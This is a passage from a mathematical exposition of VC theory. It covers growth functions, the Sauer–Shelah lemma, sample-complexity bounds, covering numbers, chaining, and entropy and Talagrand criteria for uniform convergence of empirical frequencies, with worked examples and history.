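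This controls only the difference between the two error rates, not how small either one is. A class with a single concept has complexity 0 but fits badly unless the target is close to that concept. Learning is also possible when the complexity is large. The finite subsets of $[0,1]$ have the maximum complexity under the uniform distribution but are still consistently learnable, and large neural networks can fit random labels yet predict well when trained on real ones.

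## Finite VC dimension: one sample size for every distribution

Massart's lemma bounds Rademacher complexity using the number of labellings a class produces on a sample, and the bound does not involve the distribution. If the class produces few labellings on every sample, one sample size therefore works for all distributions. The maximum number of labellings on n points is at most a polynomial in n if the VC dimension is finite, and 2^n for every n if it is infinite.

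### The growth function

The growth function $m(n)$ of a class is the largest number of different labellings the class can produce on $n$ points, over all choices of the points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced it to measure the size of an infinite class. It never exceeds $2^n$, and it equals $2^n$ exactly when the class shatters some set of $n$ points.

Given a finite set of points on the line, an interval can pick out nothing or a run of consecutive points. Ten points have $10\cdot11/2=55$ such runs, so intervals produce 56 of the 1,024 possible labellings. On twenty points they produce 211 of more than a million. On three points, intervals miss only the pattern that includes the outer two without the middle one. This restriction applies to every triple, so it rules out nearly all labellings of twenty points.

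### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

This happens in every class of finite VC dimension. If the dimension is $d$, then

$$m(n)\le\Phi_d(n)=\binom n0+\binom n1+\dots+\binom nd .$$

The proof is by induction on $n$, and it works for any collection of labellings that shatters no $d+1$ of the points. If $d=0$, each point has the same label in every labelling, so there is only one labelling, and $\Phi_0(n)=1$. For larger $d$, we remove the last point. If $a$ labellings of the remaining $n-1$ points extend to the removed point in only one way and $b$ extend in both ways, the original collection has $a+2b=(a+b)+b$ members.

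The $a+b$ labellings of the remaining points shatter no $d+1$ points, so by induction $a+b\le\Phi_d(n-1)$. The $b$ labellings that extend both ways cannot shatter $d$ points, because adding the removed point would give a shattered set of size $d+1$. So $b\le\Phi_{d-1}(n-1)$. By Pascal's rule, the two bounds add up to $\Phi_d(n)$.

For intervals on ten points, removing the rightmost point leaves $a+b=46$ labellings of the other nine. Ten of these, the empty one and the nine runs that end at the ninth point, extend both ways. The total is therefore $46+10=56$, so intervals attain the bound of $1+10+45$.

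For $n\ge d$ a simpler bound is often enough. Multiplying the $i$-th term by $(n/d)^{d-i}$, which is at least 1, and applying the binomial theorem gives

$$\Phi_d(n)\le\Big(\frac nd\Big)^d\Big(1+\frac dn\Big)^n\le\Big(\frac{en}{d}\Big)^d .$$

No class therefore has a growth function like $2^{\sqrt n}$, which lies between the polynomials and $2^n$.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis found the function $\Phi$ while counting the labellings of $n$ data points that half-spaces of the form $\{x:\langle x,\varphi\rangle\ge1\}$ produce in $k$-dimensional space. Each data point $x$ defines a hyperplane $\langle x,\varphi\rangle=1$ in the space of vectors $\varphi$, and all the vectors in one cell between these hyperplanes give the same labelling. The $n$ hyperplanes cut the space into at most $\Phi_k(n)$ cells, so there are at most $\Phi_k(n)$ labellings.

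Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) traces the history of the lemma. Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced it in 1968 without a proof, probably because the journal allowed only three pages. Norbert Sauer proved it in 1972 after Paul Erdős passed on the question during a visit to Calgary. Sauer also recalled hearing that Saharon Shelah had asked Micha Perles for a proof and received one, but that both forgot about it and Shelah asked again. Sauer's bound is tighter than Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 bound, and according to Dudley it is optimal. The 1971 bound has a degree one higher because its exponent is the smallest size at which the class shatters no set. For intervals on ten points, the 1971 argument allows up to 175 labellings and Sauer's allows 56. Both bounds are polynomial, which is enough for uniform convergence.

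### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis theorem

The theorem of 1971 combines this count with symmetrisation. For every distribution $\mu$,

$$P\big(D_n(\mathcal C,\mu)>\varepsilon\big)\le4\,m(2n)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

If the VC dimension is $d$, the factor $m(2n)$ is at most $(2en/d)^d$ once $2n\ge d$. A polynomial multiplied by a decaying exponential tends to zero, so the class is uniformly Glivenko–Cantelli. Vapnik and Chervonenkis recover Glivenko's theorem this way, since half-lines have $m(n)=n+1$. The same argument covers half-spaces in any finite dimension.

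To find a sufficient sample size, set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and take logarithms. This gives the requirement

$$n\ge\frac8{\varepsilon^2}\Big(d\ln\frac{2en}d+\ln\frac4\delta\Big),$$

which has $n$ on both sides. The logarithm lies below each of its tangent lines, so $\ln(n/d)\le\alpha n/d-\ln\alpha-1$ for every $\alpha>0$. With $\alpha=\varepsilon^2/16$, the term containing $n$ on the right becomes $n/2$. Moving it to the left shows that

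$$n\ge\frac{16}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(d\ln\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2}+\ln\frac4\delta\Big)$$

is enough. This sample size is of order $(d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. It depends on the class only through $d$ and does not depend on the distribution at all.

The Rademacher bound leads to the same order with better constants. Massart's lemma, with the labels coded as $\pm1/2$, gives

$$D_n(\mathcal C,\mu)\le\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(en/d)}n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

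with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a class of dimension 10 and a sample of 100,000 points, the right-hand side is just under 0.05 at 95% confidence.

Csikós and Mustafa (2020), in *Optimal Approximations Made Easy*, give a more intuitive proof for finite populations that needs no second sample. In a population $X$ of $N$ points, the sets $C$ in the class pick out at most $(eN/d)^d$ different subsets $C\cap X$. By the union bound, a random sample of order $d\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ represents all of them accurately. They then treat this sample as the population and draw a smaller subsample from it, whose size depends on $\ln\ln N$. A few more rounds remove the dependence on $N$. The errors add up, but there are few rounds, and a random subsample of a random sample is itself a random sample of the original population.

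### Infinite dimension: a bad distribution for every sample size

The converse uses the same construction as for the finite subsets of $\mathbb N$. Suppose the class shatters arbitrarily large finite sets. For a sample size $n$, let $\mu$ be uniform on a shattered set of at least $2n$ points. Some concept contains the sample points and no others from the set, so its empirical frequency is 1 and its probability is at most one half.

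The gap is therefore at least one half on every possible sample. Starting from a shattered set of $100n$ points raises it to at least 0.99. Since such a distribution exists for every $n$, no single sample size works for all distributions. So a class that satisfies the usual measurability conditions is uniformly Glivenko–Cantelli exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Those conditions are needed only to prove that finite dimension implies convergence.

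The bad distribution changes with $n$, so a class of infinite VC dimension can still be universally Glivenko–Cantelli. The class of finite subsets of $\mathbb N$ is an example.

### Which classes have finite dimension

Half-spaces in $\mathbb R^k$ have VC dimension $k+1$. They shatter the $k+1$ corners of a simplex, the $k$-dimensional version of a triangle. They shatter no larger set because, by Radon's theorem, any $k+2$ points can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. A half-space that contained one group and missed the other would contain the first group's hull and miss the second's, which is impossible because the hulls share a point.

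Rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. They shatter the points $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(-1,0)$, because the smallest rectangle around any selection of these leaves out the rest. No five points can be shattered. Among any five, choose a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point. These are at most four distinct points, so at least one other remains, and every rectangle that contains the chosen points also contains it. The same argument gives dimension $2k$ for boxes in $\mathbb R^k$.

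The class of convex sets in the plane has infinite VC dimension, because given any finite set of points on a circle, inscribed polygons can pick out every subset. The class is still Glivenko–Cantelli for the uniform distribution on a disc.

In the examples with finite dimension, the dimension is close to the number of parameters needed to specify a set. That is not a general rule. For each real number $t$, let

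$$C_t=\{x:\sin(2\pi tx)>0\}.$$

This class has a single parameter but infinite VC dimension. It shatters $\{1,2,4,\dots,2^{r-1}\}$ for every $r$, because the binary digits of $t$ can encode any labelling of these points. Suppose $t$ lies between 0 and 1 and its binary expansion has $r$ digits after the point, followed by a final 1. Multiplying $t$ by $2^{i-1}$ moves its $i$-th digit to the first place after the point. The sine is positive if that digit is 0, because the fractional part then lies strictly between 0 and 1/2, and negative if it is 1. For example, the digits 0, 1, 0 and the final 1 give $t=5/16$, which picks out 1 and 4 but not 2. The three angles are 112.5°, 225° and 450°, and their sines are positive, negative and positive.

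The class is not Glivenko–Cantelli even for the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$. By Kronecker's theorem on simultaneous approximation, for almost every sample and each labelling of it, some large $t$ fits that labelling. So at every sample size, some set $C_t$ has empirical frequency 1 but probability close to one half.

| Class | Parameters | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Half-lines $(-\infty,t]$ | 1 | 1 |
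| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Half-spaces in $\mathbb R^k$ | $k$ | $k+1$ |
| Boxes in $\mathbb R^k$ with sides parallel to the axes | $2k$ | $2k$ |
| Convex sets in the plane | no finite number | infinite |
| Sets where $\sin(2\pi tx)>0$ | 1 | infinite |

The number of parameters can also exceed the VC dimension. Writing the endpoint of a half-line as a sum $t_1+\dots+t_{1000}$ gives the class a thousand parameters, but it contains the same half-lines and still has VC dimension 1.

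### How much data is unavoidable

The sample size derived from the 1971 theorem contains an unnecessary factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, but the dependence on $d/\varepsilon^2$ is unavoidable. Let $\mu$ be uniform on a shattered set of $d$ points. Since the class picks out every subset, the largest gap comes from the concept that contains exactly the points drawn more often than expected. That gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between frequency and probability over all $d$ points.

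For large $n$ each count is approximately normal with variance $(n/d)(1-1/d)$, and a normal variable differs from its mean by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations on average. Adding up the $d$ differences and halving gives

$$\mathbb E\,D_n(\mathcal C,\mu)\approx\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2\pi n}} .$$

Bringing this below $\varepsilon$ takes about $(d-1)/(2\pi\varepsilon^2)$ points. Even for a single event of probability one half, confidence $1-\delta$ requires a sample of order $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, so no proof can give a worst-case bound of smaller order than $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$.

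That order is also sufficient. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon et al., 2021) notes that the 1971 bounds are off by a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and credits the optimal result to Michel Talagrand's 1994 work. It also names as ingredients the chaining method, which Dudley applied to the problem in 1978, and David Haussler's 1995 covering bound.

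### Haussler's covering bound

The growth function counts two concepts as different even if they disagree on only one sample point in a million, whereas a covering number does not count such small disagreements. The distance between two concepts is the probability of their symmetric difference, and the covering number at scale $\varepsilon$ is the smallest number of sets needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of every concept in the class.

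A simple argument in *On weak $\epsilon$-nets and the Radon number* (2017) bounds this number in terms of the VC dimension. If $k$ concepts are pairwise more than $\varepsilon$ apart and we draw about $2\ln k/\varepsilon$ random points, the chance that all of the points miss the symmetric difference of a given pair is at most $1/k^2$. There are fewer than $k^2/2$ pairs, so with positive probability the points distinguish all $k$ concepts. Then $k is at most the number of labellings the class produces on those points, which is polynomial in the number of points for a class of dimension $d$. Solving this inequality for $k$ gives roughly $k\le(4/\varepsilon)^{2d}$. If no further concept can be added to the collection, every concept in the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of the $k$, so they form a cover.

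Haussler reduced the exponent to $d$ without leaving any logarithm behind. If the concepts are pairwise at least $\varepsilon$ apart, their number is at most

$$e(d+1)\Big(\frac{2e}\varepsilon\Big)^d .$$

Covering a $d$-dimensional cube with balls of radius $\varepsilon$ also takes on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ balls, so in this respect the VC dimension behaves like a geometric dimension. Half-lines, which have VC dimension 1, show that the exponent is right. Under the uniform distribution, at most 101 of them can all be at least 0.01 apart, while Haussler's bound allows 2,956, but both numbers grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

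The mathematician Jiří Matoušek wrote that the probabilistic argument in the original proof "looks like a magician's trick". A short proof by Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy (2017), in *When are epsilon-nets small?*, uses a known prediction method, the one-inclusion graph algorithm. After $n$ labelled examples, the algorithm's expected error is at most $d/(n+1)$ for every target and distribution. By Markov's inequality, $n=2d/(\varepsilon\beta)$ examples are enough for an error below $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at least $1-\beta$.

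We apply the method to each concept in a collection whose members are at least $\varepsilon$ apart. If two concepts give the sample the same labels, the method returns the same answer for both, and that answer can be within $\varepsilon/2$ of only one of them. So on any sample, the number of concepts for which the method succeeds is at most the number of labellings, which is at most $(en/d)^d=(2e/(\varepsilon\beta))^d$. Averaged over samples, the method succeeds for at least a fraction $1-\beta$ of the collection. The collection therefore has at most $(2e/(\varepsilon\beta))^d/(1-\beta)$ members, and setting $\beta=d/(d+1)$ gives Haussler's bound.

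### Chaining

Chaining uses covers at many scales to remove the logarithm. For a fixed sample, the symmetric-difference distance between two concepts under the empirical measure is the fraction of sample points on which they disagree. Haussler's bound holds for every distribution, so it holds for the empirical measure.

For each $j=1,2,3,\dots$ we can choose a cover from the class at scale $2^{-j}$ with at most $(4e^2\,2^j)^d$ members, by a slightly weaker form of Haussler's bound. At scale 1 any single concept is enough. Once $2^{-j}$ is below $1/n$, every concept $C$ agrees with some member of the cover on the whole sample. From that member we move to the nearest concept in the next coarser cover, and repeat until we reach the single concept at scale 1.

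The correlation of $C$ with the random signs is the correlation of this last concept plus the changes along the chain. The single concept has average correlation zero. The step between scales $2^{-j}$ and $2^{1-j}$ changes the label of at most $2^{1-j}n$ sample points, and there are at most as many possible steps as members in the finer cover. The proof of Massart's lemma works for these steps too, with $2^{1-j}n$ in place of $n$ in the exponent, since only that many coordinates are nonzero. Adding the contributions of all scales gives

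$$\hat R_n(\mathcal C)\le2\sqrt{\frac dn}\;\sum_{j\ge1}\sqrt{2^{-j}\ln(4e^2\,2^j)} .$$

The sum converges because the logarithm grows linearly in $j$ while $2^{-j}$ shrinks geometrically. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, with no factor of $\ln n$. Chaining removes this factor because most of the choices in the chain occur at fine scales, where they affect very few points. Massart's lemma alone does not use these relations between labellings. Combined with concentration, the bound gives the optimal sample size, of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$.

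Haussler's bound gives the correct size of the covers, but chaining removes the logarithm even without his exact exponent. A cover of size $(4/\varepsilon)^{2d}$ changes only the constant, and Csikós and Mustafa reach the optimal order with a cover whose exponent is $2d$. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) extends the $\sqrt{d/n}$ bound to concepts that are undefined at some points.

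The logarithm returns if small probabilities have to be accurate in relative terms. Suppose we want to estimate every set of probability at least $p$ to within a fraction $\alpha$ of its true probability, and every smaller set to within $\alpha p$. Li, Long and Srinivasan proved in 2001 that a sample of order

$$\frac{d\ln(1/p)+\ln(1/\delta)}{p\,\alpha^2}$$

is enough, and Csikós and Mustafa, who give a self-contained proof for finite populations, note that this is asymptotically tight. For a constant $p$, such as one half, it reduces to the optimal bound for absolute error.

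### What the constants cost

With the constants above, the chaining sum gives a bound of the optimal order, $\hat R_n\le11.4\sqrt{d/n}$. The bound from Massart's lemma has an extra logarithmic factor, but it is smaller until the sample has about $10^{113}$ points per unit of VC dimension. More careful chaining lowers the constant, but at realistic sample sizes a proof with the worse rate can easily give the better guarantee.

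Half-lines make it possible to compare the general bounds with a sharp one. Suppose we want every half-line's frequency to be within 0.1 of its probability with 95% confidence. Pestov quotes a typical general estimate,

$$\frac{128}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(d\ln\Big(\frac{2e^2}\varepsilon\ln\frac{2e}\varepsilon\Big)+\ln\frac8\delta\Big),$$

and describes it as "far from being optimal". For $d=1$ it requires about 147,000 points. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality with Massart's constant, for which Le Boudec (2026), in *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky--Kiefer--Wolfowitz--Massart Inequality*, gives a new proof, requires 185.

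| Bound | Points required for half-lines, error 0.1, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| General estimate quoted by Pestov | 147,000 |
| Chaining with the constant 11.4 | 59,000 |
| Theorem of 1971, using only $d=1$ | 19,900 |
| Theorem of 1971, using $m(n)=n+1$ | 11,500 |
| Symmetrisation with Massart's lemma, labels coded as $\pm1/2$ | 2,860 |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality | 185 |

All six numbers are valid guarantees for the same problem, and the largest is about 800 times the smallest. Much of the excess in the 1971 theorem comes from its exponent. Replacing $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$ with $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, as in Hoeffding's inequality, would reduce the figure of 11,500 to about 570. The general bounds reliably describe how the required sample grows with the dimension and the accuracy, but someone who used them to plan data collection could collect hundreds of times too much.

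## One fixed distribution: conditions on entropy and average shattering

A class of infinite VC dimension shatters arbitrarily large sets, but samples from a particular distribution may almost never contain such sets. In an extreme case given by Dudley and colleagues, the domain is the unit square and the class consists of all measurable subsets of horizontal line segments. This class shatters every finite set of points that lie at the same height, so its VC dimension is infinite. Under the uniform distribution on the square, though, no two sample points have the same height, with probability one. Every set in the class then contains at most one of the $n$ sample points and has area zero, so the largest gap between empirical and true probability is exactly $1/n$. For half-lines, whose VC dimension is 1, the gap shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

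If the square is cut into pieces, the class still has infinite VC dimension on every piece of positive area, because each such piece contains infinitely many points of some horizontal line. A criterion for one distribution therefore has to depend on the samples that distribution produces.

### Labellings, covers and shattered parts

Draw $X_1,\dots,X_n$ from $\mu$ and look at how the class behaves on this random sample. Three quantities matter:

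- $L_n$ is the number of labellings that the class produces on the sample.
- $N_n(\varepsilon)$, the empirical covering number, is the smallest number of labellings such that each of the $L_n$ labellings differs from one of them on at most $\varepsilon n$ sample points.
- $S_n$ is the size of the largest part of the sample that the class shatters.

The expectation $H_n=\mathbb E\log_2L_n$ is now called the VC entropy of the class. It is the average number of bits needed to specify one labelling. A class that shatters every sample has $H_n=n$, or one bit per sample point.

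Under mild measurability conditions, the following statements are equivalent:

- The class is Glivenko–Cantelli for $\mu$.
- The entropy per point, $H_n/n$, tends to zero.
- For every $\varepsilon>0$, $\mathbb E\log_2N_n(\varepsilon)/n$ tends to zero.
- The expected shattered fraction, $\mathbb E S_n/n$, tends to zero.

For the horizontal segments under the uniform distribution, $L_n=n+1$ and $S_n=1$, so all the limits are zero.

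The same class can lie at either extreme, depending on the distribution. Let the domain be the set of infinite sequences of zeros and ones, and let $A_j$ be the event that the $j$-th entry is 1. Devale, Devulapalli and Hanneke (2025), in *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli*, discuss the distribution whose entries are independent fair coin flips. Each $A_j$ has probability one half, but there are infinitely many of them, so with probability one some $A_j$ contains the entire sample. By the same reasoning, every labelling of the sample occurs, so $L_n=2^n$ and $S_n=n$. If each data point is instead a random number of ones followed by zeros, the events $A_j$ are nested like half-lines, so they produce at most $n+1$ labellings and their frequencies converge uniformly.

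### From few labellings to uniform convergence

The proof is a cycle of implications from the condition on labellings to the condition on covers, then to uniform convergence, then to the condition on shattered parts, and back to the condition on labellings. The first implication is immediate because the set of $L_n$ labellings covers itself, so $N_n(\varepsilon)\le L_n$.

For the next step, fix a sample and a smallest cover at scale $\varepsilon$. Replacing a labelling with the nearest member of the cover changes at most $\varepsilon n$ labels, so it changes the correlation with any random signs by at most $\varepsilon$. Massart's lemma, with the labels coded as $\pm1/2$, bounds the best correlation within the cover. Together these give

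$$\hat R_n(\mathcal C)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_n(\varepsilon)}{2n}}+\varepsilon.$$

Now average over samples. The square root is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the root is at most the root of the average:

$$R_n(\mathcal C)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb E\log_2N_n(\varepsilon)}{n}}+\varepsilon.$$

If the covering condition holds, the first term tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the Rademacher complexity is eventually below $2\varepsilon$. Since this holds for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the Rademacher complexity tends to zero and the class is Glivenko–Cantelli for $\mu$.

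### From uniform convergence to few labellings

A class that shatters the whole sample has empirical Rademacher complexity 1/2. If the class shatters only part of the sample, some concept still fits the coin flips perfectly on the largest shattered part, and the $S_n$ points there contribute $S_n/(2n)$ on average. This concept can be chosen using only the coin flips on that part, so the other points contribute zero on average, and therefore $\hat R_n(\mathcal C)\ge S_n/(2n)$.

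Random labels thus reveal any large shattered part. Symmetrisation gave $R_n\le2\,\mathbb E D_n+1/(2\sqrt n)$, and combining the two inequalities yields

$$\frac{\mathbb E S_n}{n}\le4\,\mathbb E D_n(\mathcal C,\mu)+\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

If the class is Glivenko–Cantelli, the right-hand side tends to zero and so does the shattered fraction.

It remains to return from shattered parts to labellings. On a given sample, $S_n$ is the VC dimension of the class restricted to the sample points, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives $L_n\le(en/S_n)^{S_n}$. With $f(x)=x\log_2(e/x)$ and $f(0)=0$, this reads

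$$\frac{\log_2L_n}{n}\le f\Big(\frac{S_n}{n}\Big).$$

The function $f$ is concave on $[0,1]$, and $f(x)\to 0$ as $x\to 0$. By Jensen's inequality again, $H_n/n\le f(\mathbb E S_n/n)$, so $H_n/n\to 0$ whenever $\mathbb E S_n/n\to 0$, which is the last implication needed for the equivalence. For example, if the class shatters 1% of the sample on average, its entropy is at most 0.081 bits per point.

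Two of these conditions also bound each other without any detour through random signs. A shattered part of size $S_n$ already has $2^{S_n}$ labellings, so $S_n/n$ is at most $\log_2L_n/n$. Covers are nearly as easy to compare with labellings. At most $2^{nf(\varepsilon)}$ labellings differ from a given one on at most $\varepsilon n$ points, and hence

$$\log_2L_n\le\log_2N_n(\varepsilon)+nf(\varepsilon).$$

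For sets, the covering condition is no weaker than the entropy condition, even though it counts similar labellings as one, because each labelling has too few similar ones. At scale 0.01, counting the members of a cover instead of all labellings saves at most 0.081 bits per point.

### Why the limits exist

Divide a sample of $m+n$ points into its first $m$ and its last $n$. A labelling of the whole sample consists of a labelling of each stretch, so the number for the whole is at most the product of the two numbers. Taking logarithms and expectations gives

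$$H_{m+n}\le H_m+H_n.$$

Sequences with this property are called subadditive, and Fekete's lemma of 1923 shows that $H_n/n$ converges. To prove it, fix $k$ and write $n=qk+r$ with $0\le r<k$. Then $H_n\le qH_k+H_r$, where $H_0=0$. After division by $n$, the first term tends to $H_k/k$ and the second to zero as $n$ grows. The limit superior of $H_n/n$ is therefore at most $H_k/k$ for every $k$, so $H_n/n$ converges to its infimum.

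The shattered size is also subadditive, because if the class shatters a set of sample points, it shatters the part of that set in each stretch. Covers of the two stretches combine into a cover of the whole sample at the same scale, so the logarithms of the covering numbers are subadditive too. All these limits exist for every class, whether or not frequencies converge uniformly.

Let $c$ be the limit of $H_n/n$ and $\alpha$ the limit of $\mathbb E S_n/n$. The inequalities above show that the expected largest gap lies between $\alpha/4$ and $\sqrt{2c\ln2}$, up to terms that vanish as $n$ grows. A class with very small positive entropy per point is not Glivenko–Cantelli, but its largest gap therefore settles near a small number. Since $c$ is also the infimum of the ratios $H_n/n$, the value of $H_k/k$ at any sample size $k$ is an upper bound on $c$.

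In a large sample, $\log_2L_n/n$ is usually close to its expectation. Replacing one sample point changes $\log_2L_n$ by at most 1, because adding a point at most doubles the number of labellings. By McDiarmid's inequality, $\log_2L_n/n$ for 10,000 points is therefore within 0.014 of its expectation with probability at least 95%. The shattered fraction concentrates around its expectation in the same way.

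### What was proved in 1971, 1978 and 1981

The condition $H_n/n\to0$ is the older of the two entropy criteria. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had their results in draft by July 1966, and their 1971 paper contains the proof that the condition is necessary and sufficient for uniform convergence in probability. They also show there that $H_n$ is subadditive. They obtain the limit $c$ with an argument from Khinchin's work on information theory, and use Chebyshev's inequality to show that $\log_2L_n/n$ converges to $c$ in probability.

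The 1971 paper's proof of necessity relies on the same idea as the condition on the shattered fraction, though the paper does not state that condition as a separate criterion. If $c$ is positive, then with probability tending to one the class shatters some fixed fraction of the double sample. Some concept contains exactly those points of the shattered part that fall in the first half, so its frequencies in the two halves usually differ noticeably. The proof shows that for some $\varepsilon>0$ the probability that the largest gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ tends to one, which is stronger than a failure to converge.

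Steele (1978), in *Empirical Discrepancies and Subadditive Processes*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for convergence with probability one, using entropies from the theory of subadditive processes. When a sample is split into two consecutive stretches, $\log_2L$ for the whole is at most the sum of its values on the two stretches. The 1971 proof already uses this inequality, which makes $\log_2L_n$ a subadditive process. Then $\log_2L_n/n$ converges with probability one by Kingman's subadditive ergodic theorem, which Ghoussoub and Steele (1980) state and extend in *Vector Valued Subadditive Processes and Applications in Probability*. For independent data the limit is the constant $c$, called a time constant in the theory of subadditive processes. McDiarmid's inequality and the Borel–Cantelli lemma now give the same conclusion for independent data, but McDiarmid's paper appeared eleven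 years after Steele's. Kingman's theorem also covers stationary sequences, whose observations may depend on one another.

The covering condition came last. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the uniform convergence of empirical means* (Vapnik and Červonenkis, 1981, the same two authors under another spelling) treats averages of functions and states the criterion through $\varepsilon$-entropy, the logarithm of a covering number. Devale and colleagues likewise credit them with VC entropy in 1971 and empirical covering numbers in 1981. Covering numbers are needed because counting distinct values no longer works for functions. For example, the constant functions with values between 0 and 1 take infinitely many values at a single point, even though the empirical mean of each one always equals its expectation. At scale $\varepsilon$, about $1/(2\varepsilon)$ constants cover them all.

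### Convex sets in the plane

Steele estimated the time constants for convex sets and other classes. In the plane, an elementary calculation gives the size of the largest shattered subset.

Convex sets shatter a finite set of points exactly when the points are in convex position, meaning that each is a corner of their convex hull. In that case, the convex hull of any subset contains none of the other points. Otherwise, some point lies in the convex hull of the others, and every convex set containing the others also contains it. So $S_n$ is the size of the largest subset of the sample in convex position.

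Let the sample consist of $n$ uniform points in the unit square. Anticlockwise from its lowest vertex, the boundary of a convex polygon goes right and up, then left and up, then left and down, then right and down. Each of these four stretches is a convex chain. By symmetry it is enough to bound the length of the first, in which both coordinates increase and the slopes increase from one edge to the next.

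Take $k$ of the points and number them from left to right. Their heights come in increasing order with probability $1/k!$. Given that they do, the $k-1$ horizontal steps and the $k-1$ vertical steps are independent of each other, and rearranging the steps does not change their joint distribution. Every order of the $k-1$ slopes is therefore equally likely, and they increase with probability $1/(k-1)!$. The expected number of such chains with $k$ points is

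$$\binom nk\frac1{k!\,(k-1)!}\le\frac{k\,n^k}{(k!)^3}\le k\Big(\frac{e^3n}{k^3}\Big)^k,$$

where the last step uses $k!\ge(k/e)^k$. If $k\ge3n^{1/3}$, the expression in brackets is at most $e^3/27\approx0.74$, so the expected number tends to zero. With probability tending to one, each of the four chains has at most $3n^{1/3}$ points, and the whole polygon has at most $12n^{1/3}$ corners.

The order $n^{1/3}$ is also attained. A circle inscribed in the square can be divided into about $n^{1/3}$ equal arcs. The region between each arc and its chord has area about $5.2/n$, so it contains a sample point with probability about 0.99. Choosing one point from each nonempty region gives about $0.99\,n^{1/3}$ points. These are in convex position because each chord separates its chosen point from all the others.

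For a million points, the largest shattered part therefore almost certainly has between about 90 and 1,200 points, or at most 0.12% of the sample. The shattered fraction tends to zero, and the frequencies of all convex sets converge uniformly. The logarithm of the typical number of labellings lies between constant multiples of $n^{1/3}$ and $n^{1/3}\ln n$, so the number grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than $2^n$, which is impossible for the growth function.

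Points on a circle are always in convex position, so the uniform distribution on a circle gives $S_n=n$ and $H_n=n$, and uniform convergence fails as badly as it can. In an intermediate case, each data point comes from the disc with probability one half and from its bounding circle otherwise. The class shatters all of the roughly $n/2$ circle points, and the disc adds only a number of order $n^{1/3}$. Both $\alpha$ and $c$ equal one half. The largest gap also tends to one half, because the polygon through the circle points has frequency close to 1 but excludes the circle's half of the probability.

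Steele's paper also covers lower layers, which are sets that contain everything below and to the left of each of their points. They shatter a set of points exactly when no point lies below and to the left of another, so that the heights decrease from left to right. Among $n$ uniform points in the square, the expected number of shattered subsets of size $k$ is $\binom nk/k!$, which is at most $(e^2n/k^2)^k$. The largest shattered subset thus has at most about $3\sqrt n$ points, and again the frequencies converge. On a downward-sloping line, lower layers shatter every sample of distinct points, and convergence fails.

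### No rate without the distribution

For convex sets in the square, the bound on $S_n$ gives a numerical guarantee. With a million points and at most 1,200 in convex position, $\log_2L_n$ is at most about 13,400. Massart's lemma and concentration then imply, with 95% confidence, that every convex set's frequency is within 0.14 of its probability. This calculation requires knowing that the points are uniform in the square. We couldn't get such a figure just from knowing that the entropy per point tends to zero, because a limit doesn't determine how fast the sequence converges.

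Convergence can be arbitrarily slow for the finite subsets of $\mathbb N$, even though they are Glivenko–Cantelli for every distribution and so always satisfy the entropy condition. Divide the natural numbers into consecutive blocks, the $j$-th containing $2n_j$ numbers, and give the $j$-th block total probability $2^{-j}$, spread evenly. A sample of size $n_j$ misses at least half of that block. The set of sampled values then has frequency 1 but probability at most $1-2^{-(j+1)}$, so the gap is at least $2^{-(j+1)}$. The numbers $n_1,n_2,\dots$ can grow as fast as we like, so for any proposed rate of convergence, some distribution of this form converges more slowly. If $n_3$ is a billion, for example, the gap is still at least 1/16 after a billion observations. Steele (1977), in *Families of Sample Means Converge Slowly*, proved that convergence can also be arbitrarily slow for the families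 of integrals in a large deviation theorem of Sethuraman.

The sample can partly replace the missing knowledge. Combining Massart's lemma with the bound that uses $\hat R_n$ gives, for every $\mu$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_n(\mathcal C,\mu)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln L_n}{n}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

We can evaluate the right-hand side once we have the data, provided we can count the labellings or bound their number. If its value is too large, we can collect more data, but we cannot work out from the entropy condition how much more we need.

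## One fixed distribution: Talagrand's criterion

If uniform convergence fails under $\mu$, then for some $\alpha>0$ the class shatters about $\alpha n$ points of a typical large sample of size $n$. The entropy criteria do not locate these points, or rule out that they are scattered quite differently from one sample to the next. In 1987 Michel Talagrand proved that the failure always has a fixed location.

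A measurable set $A$ is a witness of irregularity if $\mu(A)>0$ and, for every $n$, the class shatters almost every $n$-tuple of points of $A$. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have total probability zero under $n$ independent draws from $\mu$. A tuple with a repeated point never counts as shattered, because no concept can both contain a point and omit it. By Talagrand's theorem for sets, as stated in Pestov's *A note on sample complexity of learning binary output neural networks* (2010), a class is Glivenko–Cantelli for $\mu$ exactly when it has no witness of irregularity.

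The theorem needs a measurability condition, which Caramanis (2000) states in *Uniform Glivenko–Cantelli Classes*. For every $n$, the $2n$-tuples for which some concept contains the last $n$ points and none of the first $n$ must form a measurable set.

### Total failure in one region

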